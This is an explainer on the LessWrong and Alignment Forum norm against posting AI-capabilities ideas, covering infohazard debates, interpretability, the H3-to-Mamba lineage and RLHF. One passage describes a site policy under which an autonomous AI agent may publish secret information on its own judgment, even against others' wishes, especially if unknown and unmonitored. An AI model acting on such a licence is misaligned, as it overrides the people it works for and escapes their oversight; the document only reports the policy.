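# The LessWrong and Alignment Forum norm against publicly posting ideas that could advance AI capabilities

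## What does the norm ask, and where is it written down?

LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum are linked websites where researchers and interested amateurs discuss, among other things, how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing catastrophic harm. Many regular writers there hold that someone with an idea that could make AI systems more powerful should show it privately to a few trusted people before posting it, or not post it at all. They worry that very powerful AI will arrive before anyone knows how to make it safe, and that a public post could make it arrive sooner. People state this norm in posts and comments and apply it to their own drafts, but it does not appear on the two sites' main rule pages.

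### The two forums

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also co-founded the AI safety organisation Machine Intelligence Research Institute, started LessWrong in 2009 as a community blog about rationality, meaning how to reach true beliefs and make good decisions. According to LessWrong's FAQ, first published in June 2019 and updated since, his essays attracted readers who cared about both rationality and AI, and the site has covered both subjects ever since. A donation-funded nonprofit runs it. In the *New User's Guide*, as it stood in May 2024, LessWrong's lead moderator described the team as "predominantly motivated by trying to cause powerful AI outcomes to be good", so the people who write the site's rules share the concern behind the norm.

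The same team launched the Alignment Forum in 2018 as a narrower venue for research. The AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* of 2021 explains that the two sites share a codebase, a database and user accounts, and that everything on the Alignment Forum automatically appears on LessWrong too. A LessWrong post or comment appears on the Alignment Forum only if a member of that forum promotes it. In 2021 there were between 50 and 100 members, and an independent board, drawn largely from alignment organisations, oversaw major decisions. The small membership limits who may write on the Alignment Forum directly, but anyone can read the posts because they are also public on LessWrong.

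### Capabilities, alignment and hazards

Writers on both sites use *capabilities* for what AI systems can do, and *capabilities research* for work that makes them more powerful. *Alignment* is work on making AI systems pursue the aims that their designers, or humanity at large, intend. A single piece of research can be both, and the norm mainly affects whether people publish research of this kind.

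An *information hazard*, or infohazard, is a risk that arises from the spread of true information. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in a 2011 paper. *Information Hazards*, a LessWrong topic page last edited in February 2024, reproduces his definition and a long table of subtypes, including hazards involving military enemies and spoilers. The page's editors warn that excessive controls on information are also dangerous. They ask people to use the topic label for discussing hazards, not for posting them. This request covers every kind of hazard but applies only to the use of that label.

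"Infohazard" is so broad that it is awkward for talking about AI, and in July 2022 Yudkowsky published a post against using it for information that is destructive to people collectively. Some writers now use *exfohazard* for information that is safe for an individual to know but dangerous once it is common knowledge. The forums' chief example is an insight into AI capabilities, which does no harm to the person who has it but might do a great deal of harm once every AI company has it.

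In a hypothetical case, a student wants to find out when a small language model learns to admit that it does not know something. To save money, she feeds it the training texts in an unusual order, and she notices that it reaches the same test scores with a third less computing power. Her findings about admitted ignorance are alignment research, but her remark about the order of the texts is a capabilities result that anyone training a larger model could copy. Publishing everything would help both safety researchers and people training larger models. If she cuts the remark, other safety researchers cannot repeat her experiment as cheaply.

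### Ask first, or do not post

In its weak form, the norm is that the student should weigh that choice and consult somebody before she posts. A LessWrong thread called *If I encounter a capabilities paper that kinda spooks me* states this clearly. One respondent told the questioner to talk to a trusted confidant before doing anything else, because nobody thinks well about such questions alone. The respondent also advised leaning strongly towards inaction wherever a "unilateralist's curse" might apply. This means that if ten people have the same idea and nine judge it too risky to release, the tenth can still release it and so decide for everyone, though that person may have misjudged the risk.

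Others in the thread disagreed. Seth Herd recommended sharing the paper on LessWrong, in a post and in comments on relevant articles, because safety-minded readers would see it there while capabilities groups would gain little. The paper was already public, so sharing it is easier to defend than sharing the student's unpublished trick.

Another user had an idea for getting current AI systems to act more like humans, and described the dilemma on the site without revealing the idea. The user doubted that it amounted to anything but could not rule it out, and eventually told a friend who was closer to AI research and then dropped the matter. This is roughly what following the weak form of the norm looks like.

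The strong form of the norm is not to post. Its advocates would share ideas, insights and research results about AI only in private conversations among trusted alignment researchers, and they advise anyone without such contacts to stay quiet. On this view the student should withhold the whole write-up, including the part about admitted ignorance, unless she has good reason to think it helps alignment more than it helps capabilities. Thane Ruthenis went further in the title of a December 2023 post, *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models*, asking writers to take into account other people's estimates of the danger as well as their own.

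A researcher who wants to ask before posting needs someone to ask. *Private alignment research sharing and coordination*, written in September 2022 by the LessWrong user porby, describes a hypothetical independent researcher who stumbles on a training trick with obvious uses for capabilities and has no trusted contacts in the field. Porby knew of no system that would give such a person a confidential opinion, only informal circles that passed documents around.

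### What the sites have put in writing

Porby's imaginary researcher would find nothing in the Alignment Forum's FAQ telling them to hold back. Its rule of thumb is that a thought is welcome on the site if one would raise it at a research workshop or with "a colleague in your lab". The comparison is loose here, since a colleague is one known person, often under a duty of confidence, while anyone can read a post. The forum's team also lists "immediate publication" among the advantages a forum has over journals and conferences.

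The FAQ includes a small survey of what early users wanted to read. The 34 respondents rated new machine-learning research on alignment 4.2 out of 5, and new technical ideas that clearly had nothing to do with alignment 2.2, which on the survey's scale means about one post every three or four months. The question was only about interest, so the low score is no evidence that users thought such ideas were dangerous.

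A post awaiting review for the Alignment Forum is already public on LessWrong, though newcomers could easily mistake the review queue for private review. People who are not members can submit a post and wait up to three days for a decision, with at least one sentence of explanation if it is rejected. Anybody who wanted the student's trick could have copied it in that time. The post stays on LessWrong whatever the outcome, and the administrators use readers' reactions there to help them decide whether it is good enough for the Alignment Forum, which is more selective.

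LessWrong is stricter with first-time writers. Its moderators read every new user's first post or comment before it goes live, and they hold newcomers who write about AI to "particularly high standards" of quality, such as a clear introduction or some awareness of what others have already argued. According to the *New User's Guide*, they display rejected submissions on a public page, without the author's username, so that others can check the moderators' decisions. A capabilities idea could therefore fail review and remain readable. The guide ends with a short list of rules, all of them about fake accounts, dodging moderators and soliciting votes.

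Under the LessWrong FAQ, established users are welcome to post on practically any topic. The team concedes that it has no up-to-date document setting out a moderation policy for the whole site. It works by "case-law", with moderators deciding situations as they come up and writing up their reasoning. In "extremely extreme and exceedingly severe cases" they may decide that the site cannot display something, and they will then probably move it back to the author's drafts. This power could cover a dangerous idea, but the FAQ's main text does not mention capabilities ideas as such a case. When users pressed the team about removals, a moderator said they expected the team would very rarely even consider one. The moderator explained that the team had declined to promise never to remove a post because it could imagine cases in which it would regret the promise.

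Ben Pace, one of the site's administrators, came closer in March 2020. A user had argued that a post criticising the coronavirus response of the Centers for Disease Control, the US public health agency, was an infohazard and should be deleted. Pace explained why he disagreed in *Thoughts on the Scope of LessWrong's Infohazard Policies*. He gave a clear example of what he would take down, which was someone's best guess at how to build a pathogen that could kill one per cent or more of the world's population. He would move the post to drafts, talk to the author, and put the author in touch with people who had thought about the problem.

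Pace was less definite about AI capabilities. He had spent "quite some time" on how to redesign LessWrong "to allow for private discussion and vetting" of insights that might advance AI, and the site's engineers had considered features for publishing in stages. This is good evidence that the team took the worry seriously. But Pace did not set a rule, since he neither told authors to seek private review nor committed to removing a capabilities post.

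LessWrong's current private feedback service has a different purpose. The team introduced it to get more good posts published. Users with at least 100 karma (points from other users' votes) can use a button in the post editor to chat with a professional editor. In *PSA* (2025), Justis offers typo fixes, grammar checks, and comments on clarity, soundness and fit for the site. The list doesn't include hazards, though an author could presumably ask whether a draft was dangerous.

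There is also no known comment in which Oliver Habryka, Raymond Arnold or Ruben Bloom, who are among the site's moderators, explicitly advises submitting capabilities ideas for private review. Such a comment could easily go unnoticed in the sites' long threads, so this finding is less certain than the absence of such advice from the rule pages.

Forum users have pointed out the lack of a clear infohazard policy. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, published a post titled *Needed: AI infohazard policy* in September 2020. Conjecture, an AI safety company, observed at the start of its *Internal Infohazard Policy*, shared in July 2022, that very few forum posts had turned talk of infohazards into a policy that anyone could follow. In November 2022, Roman Leventov asked on LessWrong what the best current infohazard policy was for safety research on AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning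 AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work), and why the site did not promote one. Leventov wanted guidance to help writers decide whether a particular idea was hazardous, and on what grounds.

Someone replying to Leventov suspected that the absence came from a conflict between truth-seeking, which LessWrong prizes, and the censorship involved in protecting against infohazards. This is consistent with what Pace had written two years earlier, when he called open and honest discourse necessary for a healthy scientific culture and quoted Bostrom's warning that convenient exceptions can erode norms of truthful reporting. But it does not explain why the team never published a voluntary suggestion to ask somebody first, which would censor nobody. One participant in these discussions proposed help of this kind, a page listing trusted people who would give feedback in confidence.

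LessWrong's rules include an instruction to ask before publishing information that might be harmful, but it is written for AI agents. Under a policy on text by large language models, which LessWrong had adopted by March 2025, an autonomous AI agent may in nearly all cases post only in collaboration with a human who puts substantial thought and time into the text and vouches for the result. The policy makes an exception for an agent that has information that is not widely known and a "thought-through belief" that publishing it would substantially raise the chance of a good future for humanity. Such an agent may submit the information without a human partner, "even if someone would prefer that it be kept secret". If it is unsure whether the exception applies, or whether the information would make the world better or worse, it should contact a moderator. The team adds that the exception is more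 likely to apply to an agent that is the only copy of itself, is at or beyond what most experts believe to be the frontier of capabilities, and is not publicly known to exist.

The exception favours disclosure, unlike the norm for human writers, which favours silence. For doubtful cases, though, its procedure is very close to the norm's weak form, which is to consult someone with better judgement before posting. LessWrong's team left the section on AI agents unchanged in 2026, when it revised the rest of the policy and began to require labelled blocks for machine-written text.

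## Why would a safety researcher keep an idea private?

Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the mildest well-known case for restraint in his spring 2023 post *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. Interpretability is research into what goes on inside a trained AI model. Soares had long praised it in public and still considered it among the best work that many people could advance in small steps, but he did not think all of it should stay open forever.

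### Soares on interpretability

Soares guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would make AI much more powerful, and he thought that closing it would hinder the growth it needed. But if researchers ever learned enough to change humanity's prospects, he expected them to come across serious capabilities improvements before their work saved anyone. They would therefore have to start working in private at some point before they succeeded, though he did not say how they would recognise that point.

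Soares also did not explain why the capabilities insights would come first, but some of his readers suggested reasons. One pointed out that a tool for seeing why a model misbehaves is a general-purpose debugger, which helps anyone who builds models. Another had doubted that interpretability would advance capabilities, because most progress apart from scale seemed to come from researchers changing a model's design and checking whether its scores rose. This reader then heard, in a conversation with Oliver Habryka and others, that such tinkering gets more expensive as models grow, so developers may start looking for ideas in interpretability. Both reasons make Soares's order of events plausible, but researchers could still learn to spot a deceptive model before they learn to design a better one.

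Soares conceded that secrecy slows research and that publishing could in principle both shorten timelines and improve the odds of survival, though he suspected that in reality it does not. He left the decision to researchers and mainly wanted people to be able to say openly that there was a tradeoff. He also thought that stopping the open publication of direct capabilities research was much more important, and that anyone campaigning for secrecy should start there. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, posted that July, counts him among a growing number of researchers with concerns about the field.

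He wanted a network across organisations instead of open publication. Its members would share ideas freely with each other and promise not to use what they learned to push the frontier of capabilities. Researchers could still exchange ideas, much as they would within a large, trustworthy laboratory, but they would first have to build the network.

One commenter thought Soares was picturing interpretability as a search for a big insight, which a small group could find and keep to itself. The commenter saw it as building a set of tools, and argued that cars, guns and PyTorch, a software library for building AI models, became good because thousands of people used them, complained about them and made small changes. An interpretability library would have to improve the same way, but few people could use it if it were kept secret. The commenter accepted that such a library would probably speed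 up capabilities, perhaps by six months over five years, but still preferred a world where everyone could look inside their models to one where capabilities advanced more slowly and the tools didn't exist.

The six-month figure is an illustration, and someone who expected a speed-up of three years might choose differently. Much of the objection is also compatible with what Soares asked for. The student in the earlier example could release the software she wrote for studying her model and keep the order of the training texts private. Soares and the commenter disagree only when the tool itself improves leading models.

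Another reader worried that the researchers who hold back would likely be the ones who take the danger seriously, leaving the fastest progress to teams that like sharing and assume a more capable AI will be aligned. This worry applies to any voluntary restraint, and how much it matters depends on how much the cautious researchers had been contributing to capabilities.

### Work done for its own sake

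Soares had drafted a companion piece, *Request*, which he posted in May 2023. In it, he asks people who push the frontier of AI capabilities directly, and for its own sake, to stop. He believes that everyone will die if anyone builds AGI before understanding what they are doing, though he considers it imperative to build AGI eventually.

A reader asked how to judge a plan that might shorten timelines a little but might also bring aligned AI closer or give regulators clear evidence of danger. Soares replied that his request was not meant for people doing alignment work who occasionally speed up capabilities as a side effect they regret. He would make some of those tradeoffs differently, but he was not asking them to stop. This exempts most of the people the forum norm applies to.

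Another reader complained that it also gives everyone an excuse, because nobody who finds the post will think of themselves as the villain. Soares had already acknowledged that some people will pass off capabilities research as alignment. He answered that plenty of others advance capabilities openly and on purpose, and that it seemed worth asking them to stop.

The exemption assumes that people can tell the two kinds of work apart, and the commenters disagreed about this. One argued that they cannot, because the detailed debugging tools that alignment researchers want also speed up model building. Another proposed running general capabilities tests and safety tests, such as how well a method detects malicious behaviour deliberately hidden in a model, to see which scores a new technique improves. This commenter thought the field had relied too long on researchers' assurances that they had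 weighed the risks correctly. The approach suits a finished technique, but it is much less useful for an insight whose application to capabilities someone else will only find a year later.

### Leake's case against publishing

A year after Soares's request, Tamsin Leake argued for a far stricter rule in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI* (2024). Leake is co-founder and head of research at Orthogonal, a group that works on the theory of agents. She thinks a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) is much easier to build if it doesn't have to be aligned, and that many more people, with far more resources, are attempting the easier task. Alignment researchers have to finish first, so she argues that writers should ask whether a post helps alignment more than it helps capabilities, and she believes the answer is almost always no.

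One of her reasons is that alignment designs are fragile, so a developer who copies one carelessly or changes it slightly ends up with a powerful, misaligned AI. Work that makes AI understandable or helpful worries her more, since it will help anyone who wants to build anything. She also suspects that people who care about alignment tend to reason better. If so, they need other people's ideas less than capabilities researchers do, and publishing mostly helps capabilities researchers. *Interpretability externalities case study* makes a narrower version of the argument. Even if an advance in interpretability would help alignment on balance if the two fields were evenly matched, people will probably use it for capabilities, because capabilities work is easier and more people do it.

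In the comments, Leake named some exceptions, mainly research on what to aim an AI at rather than how to aim it, along with decision theory and similar subjects. These exceptions include much of her own organisation's theoretical work, but she allowed that even they might backfire.

Her point about numbers can also support publishing. When a commenter doubted that safety researchers have unusually good ideas about capabilities, Leake answered that reasonably good ideas were enough. Another commenter gave an example in which ten people work on capabilities for every one who works on safety, and all are equally able. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities, progress there would rise by about 10 per cent, whereas the commenter assumed that if they stopped publishing, the pace of safety research would halve.

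Leake cares about the relative speed of the two fields. If each in the example normally moves at a pace of 1, then even if publishing helped capabilities as much as a complete change of career would, safety would run at 1 and capabilities at 1.1, a ratio of 0.91. Silence would leave safety at 0.5 and capabilities at 1, a ratio of 0.5. On these assumptions, silence is better only if it slows safety research by less than about 9 per cent. But the commenter chose the halving for illustration, and the result would be different if safety research helps capabilities out of proportion to its size, as another participant thought it already had. Leake had accepted that silence would make alignment harder, but she thought it was worthwhile because alignment needs more work that has to happen in sequence, which makes extra time especially valuable.

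She also rejected the excuse that a post is too minor to matter. If it pushes in the wrong direction, she wrote, it makes little difference how far it pushes. She argued that even when an idea is already mostly known, nobody should help it spread further, because a new post draws attention to it.

One commenter replied that someone who accepts no capabilities progress will not be allowed to do anything. A group has to set a limit above zero before its members can talk about AI. Another commenter asked where Leake would draw the line, and whether the computing pioneers Alan Turing and Charles Babbage should have kept their work to themselves.

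Leake's limit is not strictly zero, since she would accept a post that speeds up capabilities if it speeds up alignment more. But she also says it is hard to know which posts do so, and a writer who cannot tell and must avoid even the smallest net harm will in practice post nothing. The commenter is therefore right about the effect of the rule. The size of the harm matters too, because a writer who is unsure whether a post would do more good or harm can reasonably take a small risk for a large possible benefit. Later in the discussion, Leake took a much milder position than her title suggests. She agreed that people should do whatever works out best overall, and said she had written the post because many people publish by default and never weigh the question.

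### Helpful AI and the market

Habryka offered a more moderate defence under Leake's post. A critic had found it strange to worry about helpful AI when the usual fear was that nobody knew how to make AI helpful at all. Habryka thought the critic made good points, but he distinguished AI that does what its user wants in the short term from AI that is properly aligned. He thought progress on the first kind mostly makes the world slightly worse, because developers will use it to build dangerous systems faster.

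Habryka was also thinking about investors. A company can earn billions of dollars from a more capable AI, while the risk of extinction falls on everyone and is not among the company's costs. Research that makes AI more profitable therefore draws money into building more of it, even if no competitor copies the technique. In the comments under Soares's request, somebody had advised a job-seeker to work on applications of existing AI, arguing that only the frontier was dangerous. If Habryka is right, a very profitable application can be dangerous too.

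Habryka's argument would change the student's decision. She had assumed that her findings about chatbots admitting what they do not know were the safe part of her write-up, but customers will pay more for a chatbot that does this. Private review would not help much, because a company can sell a better product without publishing how it works. The argument is therefore a better guide to which research to do than to which results to post.

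Attention to AI can also help safety. One of Leake's critics observed that visible capability advances had been among the main things that made progress on AI policy possible. Leake thinks, though she is not sure, that attention does more harm by showing some people that AI is powerful and leading them to build it than it does good by alarming others.

### Keeping other people's secrets

A researcher who follows the milder form of the norm and consults a colleague has to trust that colleague to keep the idea private. Ruthenis addressed this problem in *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models*. Alignment researchers have very different views of how AI could go wrong, so an idea that one considers dangerous often looks trivial or absurd to another. Nobody knows whose view is roughly correct. If everyone repeats whatever they personally find harmless, either the truly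 dangerous idea gets out or people stop confiding in anyone who disagrees with them.

Ruthenis therefore asks people to keep such information to themselves even when they think the fear is silly. He makes an exception for anything they already knew or later discover for themselves. Otherwise, a stranger could forbid someone from ever mentioning birds by declaring birds a hazard. Under these rules, confiding in someone makes a leak no more likely.

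One reader took this to mean that if Alice told him about her research, he would have to keep it secret just because Bob, who had nothing to do with it, thought it dangerous. Ruthenis confirmed that only the fears of the person who shared the information count. The reader then restated the rule more exactly, saying that someone who learns something from a worried colleague must not tell anyone before the date they would have learned it without that colleague.

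In this form it is close to ordinary confidentiality. It is much easier to accept than Leake's rule because it doesn't restrict a person's own ideas. But the date is hard to estimate. Ruthenis himself noted that a hint can steer someone's research without their noticing, so that they later "discover" what a colleague had told them and believe they are free to publish it.

### Machines that read old posts

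In September 2025 a LessWrong user published an essay on how much people should speculate about the limits of large language models. The user disputed the reassurance, which writers often give themselves, that hardly anyone will read a speculative post. The author was almost certainly Ruthenis, who had posted *A Bear Case* that March, arguing that no known way of improving these models would lead to AGI. The September essay links to that post, and its author admits to mixed feelings about an earlier sceptical post that had reached about 400 karma.

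Safety researchers need to know what language models cannot do, and why, to judge how soon they might become dangerous. Developers want to know the same things so that they can fix those limitations. People usually defend open discussion by saying that the big AI companies employ world-class researchers who have already thought of everything. One essay questioned this, because a large company can pursue only so many ideas at once and its staff tend to share the same fashions and blind spots. People who believe the companies are wrong about the danger of AI must also think they understand something about AI better than the companies do, so they should expect to have some better ideas about capabilities too.

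The author replied to the hope that nobody will read a post by saying that a machine might. By 2027 a company could give a language model a billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word) and ask it to look for good, overlooked capabilities ideas. In March 2026, according to Simon Willison's Weblog, Anthropic made a limit of one million tokens, a thousandth of that amount, generally available for two of its models. But a model would not need to take in a billion tokens at once, since it can also search an archive and read one post at a time. *Consider keeping your threat models private* raises the related possibility that public descriptions of new ways for AI to cause harm will end up in the text companies use to train their models.

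If this is right, an obscure post is not safe just because people ignored it at the time, and a writer has to consider future models that might read it. But a model good enough to recognise an overlooked idea in an old thread may also be good enough to think of it unaided, in which case the post would make little difference. The essay does not propose a rule. It treats a detailed blueprint for AGI as clearly too much to post, and even the bare claim that language models will never become AGI as possibly too much, if the claim were true and convinced the people building those models.

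## Have safety researchers' posts sped up AI capabilities?

All these arguments for restraint assume that what safety researchers publish can noticeably speed up AI capabilities. People on the forums debated this mostly in theory until December 2022, when a group based largely at Stanford released a language model design called H3 (Hungry Hungry Hippo). The group said its work drew on interpretability research by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

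### The H3 case

Most chatbots are transformers, neural networks built around a mechanism called attention. Attention compares each token with every earlier one, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. A state space model instead keeps a running summary of fixed size. For each token, it computes new summary = A × old summary + B × new token, and then output = C × new summary + D × new token, where A, B, C and D are grids of numbers learned in training. The amount of computation grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text, but the summary can lose details. In 2022, these models were clearly worse at language than transformers.

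Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, wanted to know why. They drew on Anthropic's *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), which describes induction heads, pairs of components inside a transformer that work together to continue patterns. If a text contains "The cat sat on the mat" and later "The cat", induction heads make the model more likely to continue with "sat on the mat". Fu and colleagues used a simple test of this ability, in which a model reads a string of symbols and must repeat the one that followed a special marker. In a second test, called associative recall, a model that reads "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a" should answer "2", because "2" followed the first "a".

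The existing state space models did poorly on both tests. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models could not reliably recall what came after a particular token, or compare tokens that were far apart, and designed H3 to do both. An H3 layer joins two state space models by multiplication. In the example, the first keeps the latest few tokens, so the layer can detect that the 2 came straight after an "a" and pass it to the second. The second stores the 2, and another multiplication outputs it when the next "a" appears.

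The table shows results for small models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Model | Induction-head test (%) | Associative recall (%) | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state space model) | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces plus two attention layers | – | – | 19.8 |
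| H3 plus two attention layers | – | – | 19.6 |

H3 nearly matched the transformer, and beat it when given two attention layers. But Gated State Spaces, which had failed both tests, did almost as well as the H3 hybrid once it also had two attention layers. H3's design therefore improved the result by three points in a model without attention but only 0.2 in the hybrid, the version Fu and colleagues scaled up. Their largest hybrid had 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and averaged 56.8 per cent on a set of language tasks, against 55.5 for the best transformer of that size in their comparison. A smaller hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a similar transformer. H3 was still far from the frontier, since OpenAI's GPT-3 already had 175 billion parameters in 2020.

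Part of H3's design came from outside interpretability. The recall test dates from 2016 work on memory in neural networks, and the multiplication came from an older method called linear attention. Anthropic's paper mainly gave Fu and colleagues a reason to think these two abilities mattered for language.

H3 still alarmed some safety researchers. *Interpretability externalities case study* presented it as the first real example of a worry that had been mostly theoretical, and pointed to a second design, Hyena, which built on H3 and also credited the induction-heads work. The post said that neither was likely to shorten timelines much, and that this type of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art. But H3 showed that understanding a model can help people build a better one. The post described this as a strong argument against publishing most good interpretability research,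 but expressed uncertainty because secrecy would also have serious downsides.

Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, replied in 2023 that H3 should not change anyone's mind much. He said people had credited interpretability with improvements before, but as far as he knew, none of these had contributed to state-of-the-art models. He added that because so few such advances last, it is hard to predict from past cases when one will, and its effect could be very large.

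The architecture has since done much better than the case study's writer expected. Tri Dao, one of H3's two lead authors, went on to develop Mamba with Albert Gu. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) simplified H3's design and let the model choose, token by token, what to keep in its summary, again using an induction-heads task as motivation. *Gated Delta Networks* (2024) improved on Mamba's successor, Mamba-2. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang et al., 2025) offered a model built on a finer-grained version of that design, Kimi Delta Attention, as a direct replacement for full-attention models. NVIDIA (2025) built its Nemotron 3 models with many Mamba-2 layers and only a few attention layers, and reported that the smallest generated text 3.3 times as fast as a transformer of similar size.

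The Chinese company Moonshot used Kimi Delta Attention in Kimi K3, which it described as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters (Kimi, 2026). According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, three of every four attention layers in K3 use Kimi Delta Attention. Chan's observation was fair in 2023, but some of the largest open models now use distant relatives of H3.

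It is much harder to say how much of this depended on Anthropic's paper. H3's short memory of recent tokens survives in later models as a "short convolution", which blends each token with the few before it, and *Dynamic Short Convolutions Improve Transformers* (2026) reports that Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet predict text less well without it. But Gu and Dao describe H3's version as a standard local convolution, so somebody else could easily have added it. Work on state space models also began before the induction-heads paper, and companies already had strong reasons to want cheaper processing of long texts. Moonshot attributes a roughly 2.5-fold gain in training efficiency to K3's new architecture, data and training methods together, so the figure doesn't isolate the contribution of Kimi Delta Attention, let alone that of H3. Interpretability probably brought this line of models forward somewhat,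 but there is no good evidence that it did so by years.

### Did RLHF bring chatbots forward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a stronger example for defenders of the norm. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that the second predicts people will rate highly. Paul Christiano and other researchers developed the method from 2017, with AI safety as one of their main motives. OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT.

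Christiano defended this work in January 2023, in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers could not usefully study harder alignment problems until they had tried the basic solution. He also thought RLHF mattered little to companies' profits then, because training a model to imitate good answers written by people worked nearly as well. He expected that others would have adopted RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. In his view, holding it back might also have led people to underestimate AI for longer, causing more abrupt change when they found out what it could do.

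Oliver Habryka objected that ChatGPT had just become a huge success, and that RLHF was almost the only difference between it and GPT-3. Christiano replied that RLHF had made only a modest difference compared with OpenAI's earlier models trained by imitation. He gave more weight to ChatGPT being a conversational assistant that anybody could easily try.

A 2022 OpenAI experiment gives each of them some support. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. This shows how much such training can improve a product. But the smaller model had first learned to imitate answers written by people, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training on human ratings.

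The dispute resurfaced in 2024 in the comments on Tamsin Leake's essay. One commenter credited RLHF with turning OpenAI's text predictors into a generally useful product. Another doubted that RLHF had advanced capabilities at all, since it can make a model worse at tasks such as chess. Even so, Habryka's worry about investment would still stand, because a slightly less capable model that is much easier to use can still bring in more money.

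If Christiano is right about imitation, RLHF probably brought useful chatbots forward by months rather than years. Those months may have mattered, given how much investment followed ChatGPT. But the RLHF example is a weak argument for keeping results private. Christiano worked at OpenAI when he helped develop the method, so secrecy would have kept it from OpenAI's competitors, but OpenAI could still have used it to build ChatGPT.

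### What an idea is worth

Leo Gao, another alignment researcher, replied to Leake that he was sympathetic to caution but that her advice would substantially hurt alignment. He thought she greatly underestimated how hard it is to have an idea that helps capabilities much. He argued that most machine-learning papers make no real progress, and that someone with a good idea but no strong reputation will struggle to convince other researchers, who are busy with their own plans. In his view, researchers ignore most high-level ideas until they see experimental evidence, and the valuable knowledge is which ideas are correct.

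Chan agreed, arguing that some of the most useful techniques in deep learning, such as the training method Adam, had worked for reasons other than those their inventors gave, while much clever theory had led nowhere. He thought people outside the leading companies often overestimate how new their ideas are, because much frontier research is secret. He added that if they are too scared to test an idea, they may never discover that it is bad.

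Chan made an exception for anyone who finds a cheap way to improve training or use computer chips more efficiently, and then confirms it in small or medium-sized experiments. He asked such people to reconsider publishing. The exception covers the student in the earlier example, because she has measured a one-third saving in computing power. Gao's and Chan's arguments therefore support posting most speculative ideas, but not her training trick.

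Chan also pressed Leake for examples of alignment work that had produced capabilities insights, since he knew of very few, if any. He suggested that a trusted third party could check any examples that were too dangerous to publish. Another participant claimed to know of things that nobody should have published, but said that listing them would defeat the purpose. The public record is an imperfect guide because people are least willing to discuss the most harmful cases, but a claim that nobody can check is not much evidence that such cases exist.

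A different reply to Gao's view appears in the comments on *the problem with infohazards as a concept*, a LessWrong post that shared Beren Millidge's critique of excessive secrecy. One commenter argued that a few compact ideas drive whole fields, citing quantum mechanics and the use of stochastic gradient descent, a standard method, to train very deep neural networks. Once someone has the central idea, the commenter argued, many people can work out its consequences, so a single leaked insight could matter enormously. The poster replied that putting an idea into practice is often harder than having it, and that deep learning had advanced largely through more data and computing power, with theory lagging behind.

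The commenters then argued about Claude Shannon, the Bell Labs mathematician who founded information theory in the 1940s. Shannon showed that every communication channel has a capacity, measurable in bits, and that a suitable code can make errors as rare as one likes if the message source produces less information than the channel can carry. One participant thought nobody else had been close to this result. The inventors of the transistor, also at Bell Labs, had worried that rivals would beat them to it, but there is no sign that Shannon had such rivals. Richard Hamming, who shared an office with Shannon, devised the first efficient error-correcting code within a few years.

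Another participant doubted that Shannon had sped up practical technology much, arguing that few people had needed such codes before digital computers, which had only just arrived, and that engineers would soon have invented something similar. A third commenter thought the main question was whether other people can see the problem. Many teams were trying to replace the vacuum tube, this commenter argued, but hardly anyone had noticed that there was a general theory of information to find.

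Most capabilities research looks more like the transistor. Every AI company wants cheaper training and longer memory, and many people are working on both, so a post that solves one of these problems probably makes the solution arrive only slightly sooner. A post that reveals a problem nobody had noticed could make a much larger difference, but by Gao's argument it would also be the least likely to persuade anyone.

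### Greenblatt's estimate

The earlier example came from Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety. It assumed that safety researchers would speed up capabilities progress by at most 10 per cent if they switched entirely to capabilities work, and that not publishing would halve the pace of safety research. His figures also show how much safety research would have to help capabilities before the benefit of not publishing equalled the harm.

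If ordinary safety research, once published, helps capabilities *k* times as much as the same amount of direct capabilities work, silence prevents a capabilities gain of at most 10*k* per cent and reduces safety progress by 50 per cent. If a percentage point counts equally in both fields, the two effects balance when *k* is 5. Safety research would then have to advance capabilities five times as effectively as work intended to advance them. Silence is even harder to justify by Leake's own standard, the speed of safety relative to capabilities. That ratio is 1/(1 + 0.1*k*) with publishing and 0.5 with silence, so the two are equal only when *k* is 10.

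Defenders of the norm can reject several of these assumptions. Researchers who share results privately may lose much less than half their speed. If they lose only 10 per cent, the break-even value of *k* in the equal-weight calculation falls from 5 to 1. Leake would also reject the equal weighting, given the value she puts on extra time.

Some people think most published safety research does little for safety, so slowing it would do almost no harm. Chan suspected this was his main disagreement with Leake. He wrote that if he believed it, he would want people to stop doing the research altogether, and he asked her to argue for it openly.

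An average is not very informative if one post in ten thousand causes most of the harm, as the compact-ideas view suggests could happen. Greenblatt accepted that safety researchers could substantially shorten timelines if their work was better for capabilities than research aimed at capabilities, but he doubted that it was. He thought it more plausible that people worried about safety had shortened timelines by taking jobs in capabilities research. Even if he is wrong, a few very harmful posts would justify looking for those posts but not withholding the rest.

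A commenter on the H3 case study also pointed out that insights don't necessarily help capabilities more than alignment just because capabilities work is easier. If there are already many ways to make AI more powerful, another may add little, while one workable way to align it could be extremely valuable.

### The evidence by late 2026

Studying how networks work inside has led to other model improvements besides H3. The Stanford linguist Christopher Potts describes several in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He recounts that researchers in 2013 used a new way of examining networks to find a state-of-the-art image classifier, and that later work on the internals of vision models led to better ones. He also credits careful study of transformers with better ways of representing word order, which helped make today's very long inputs possible.

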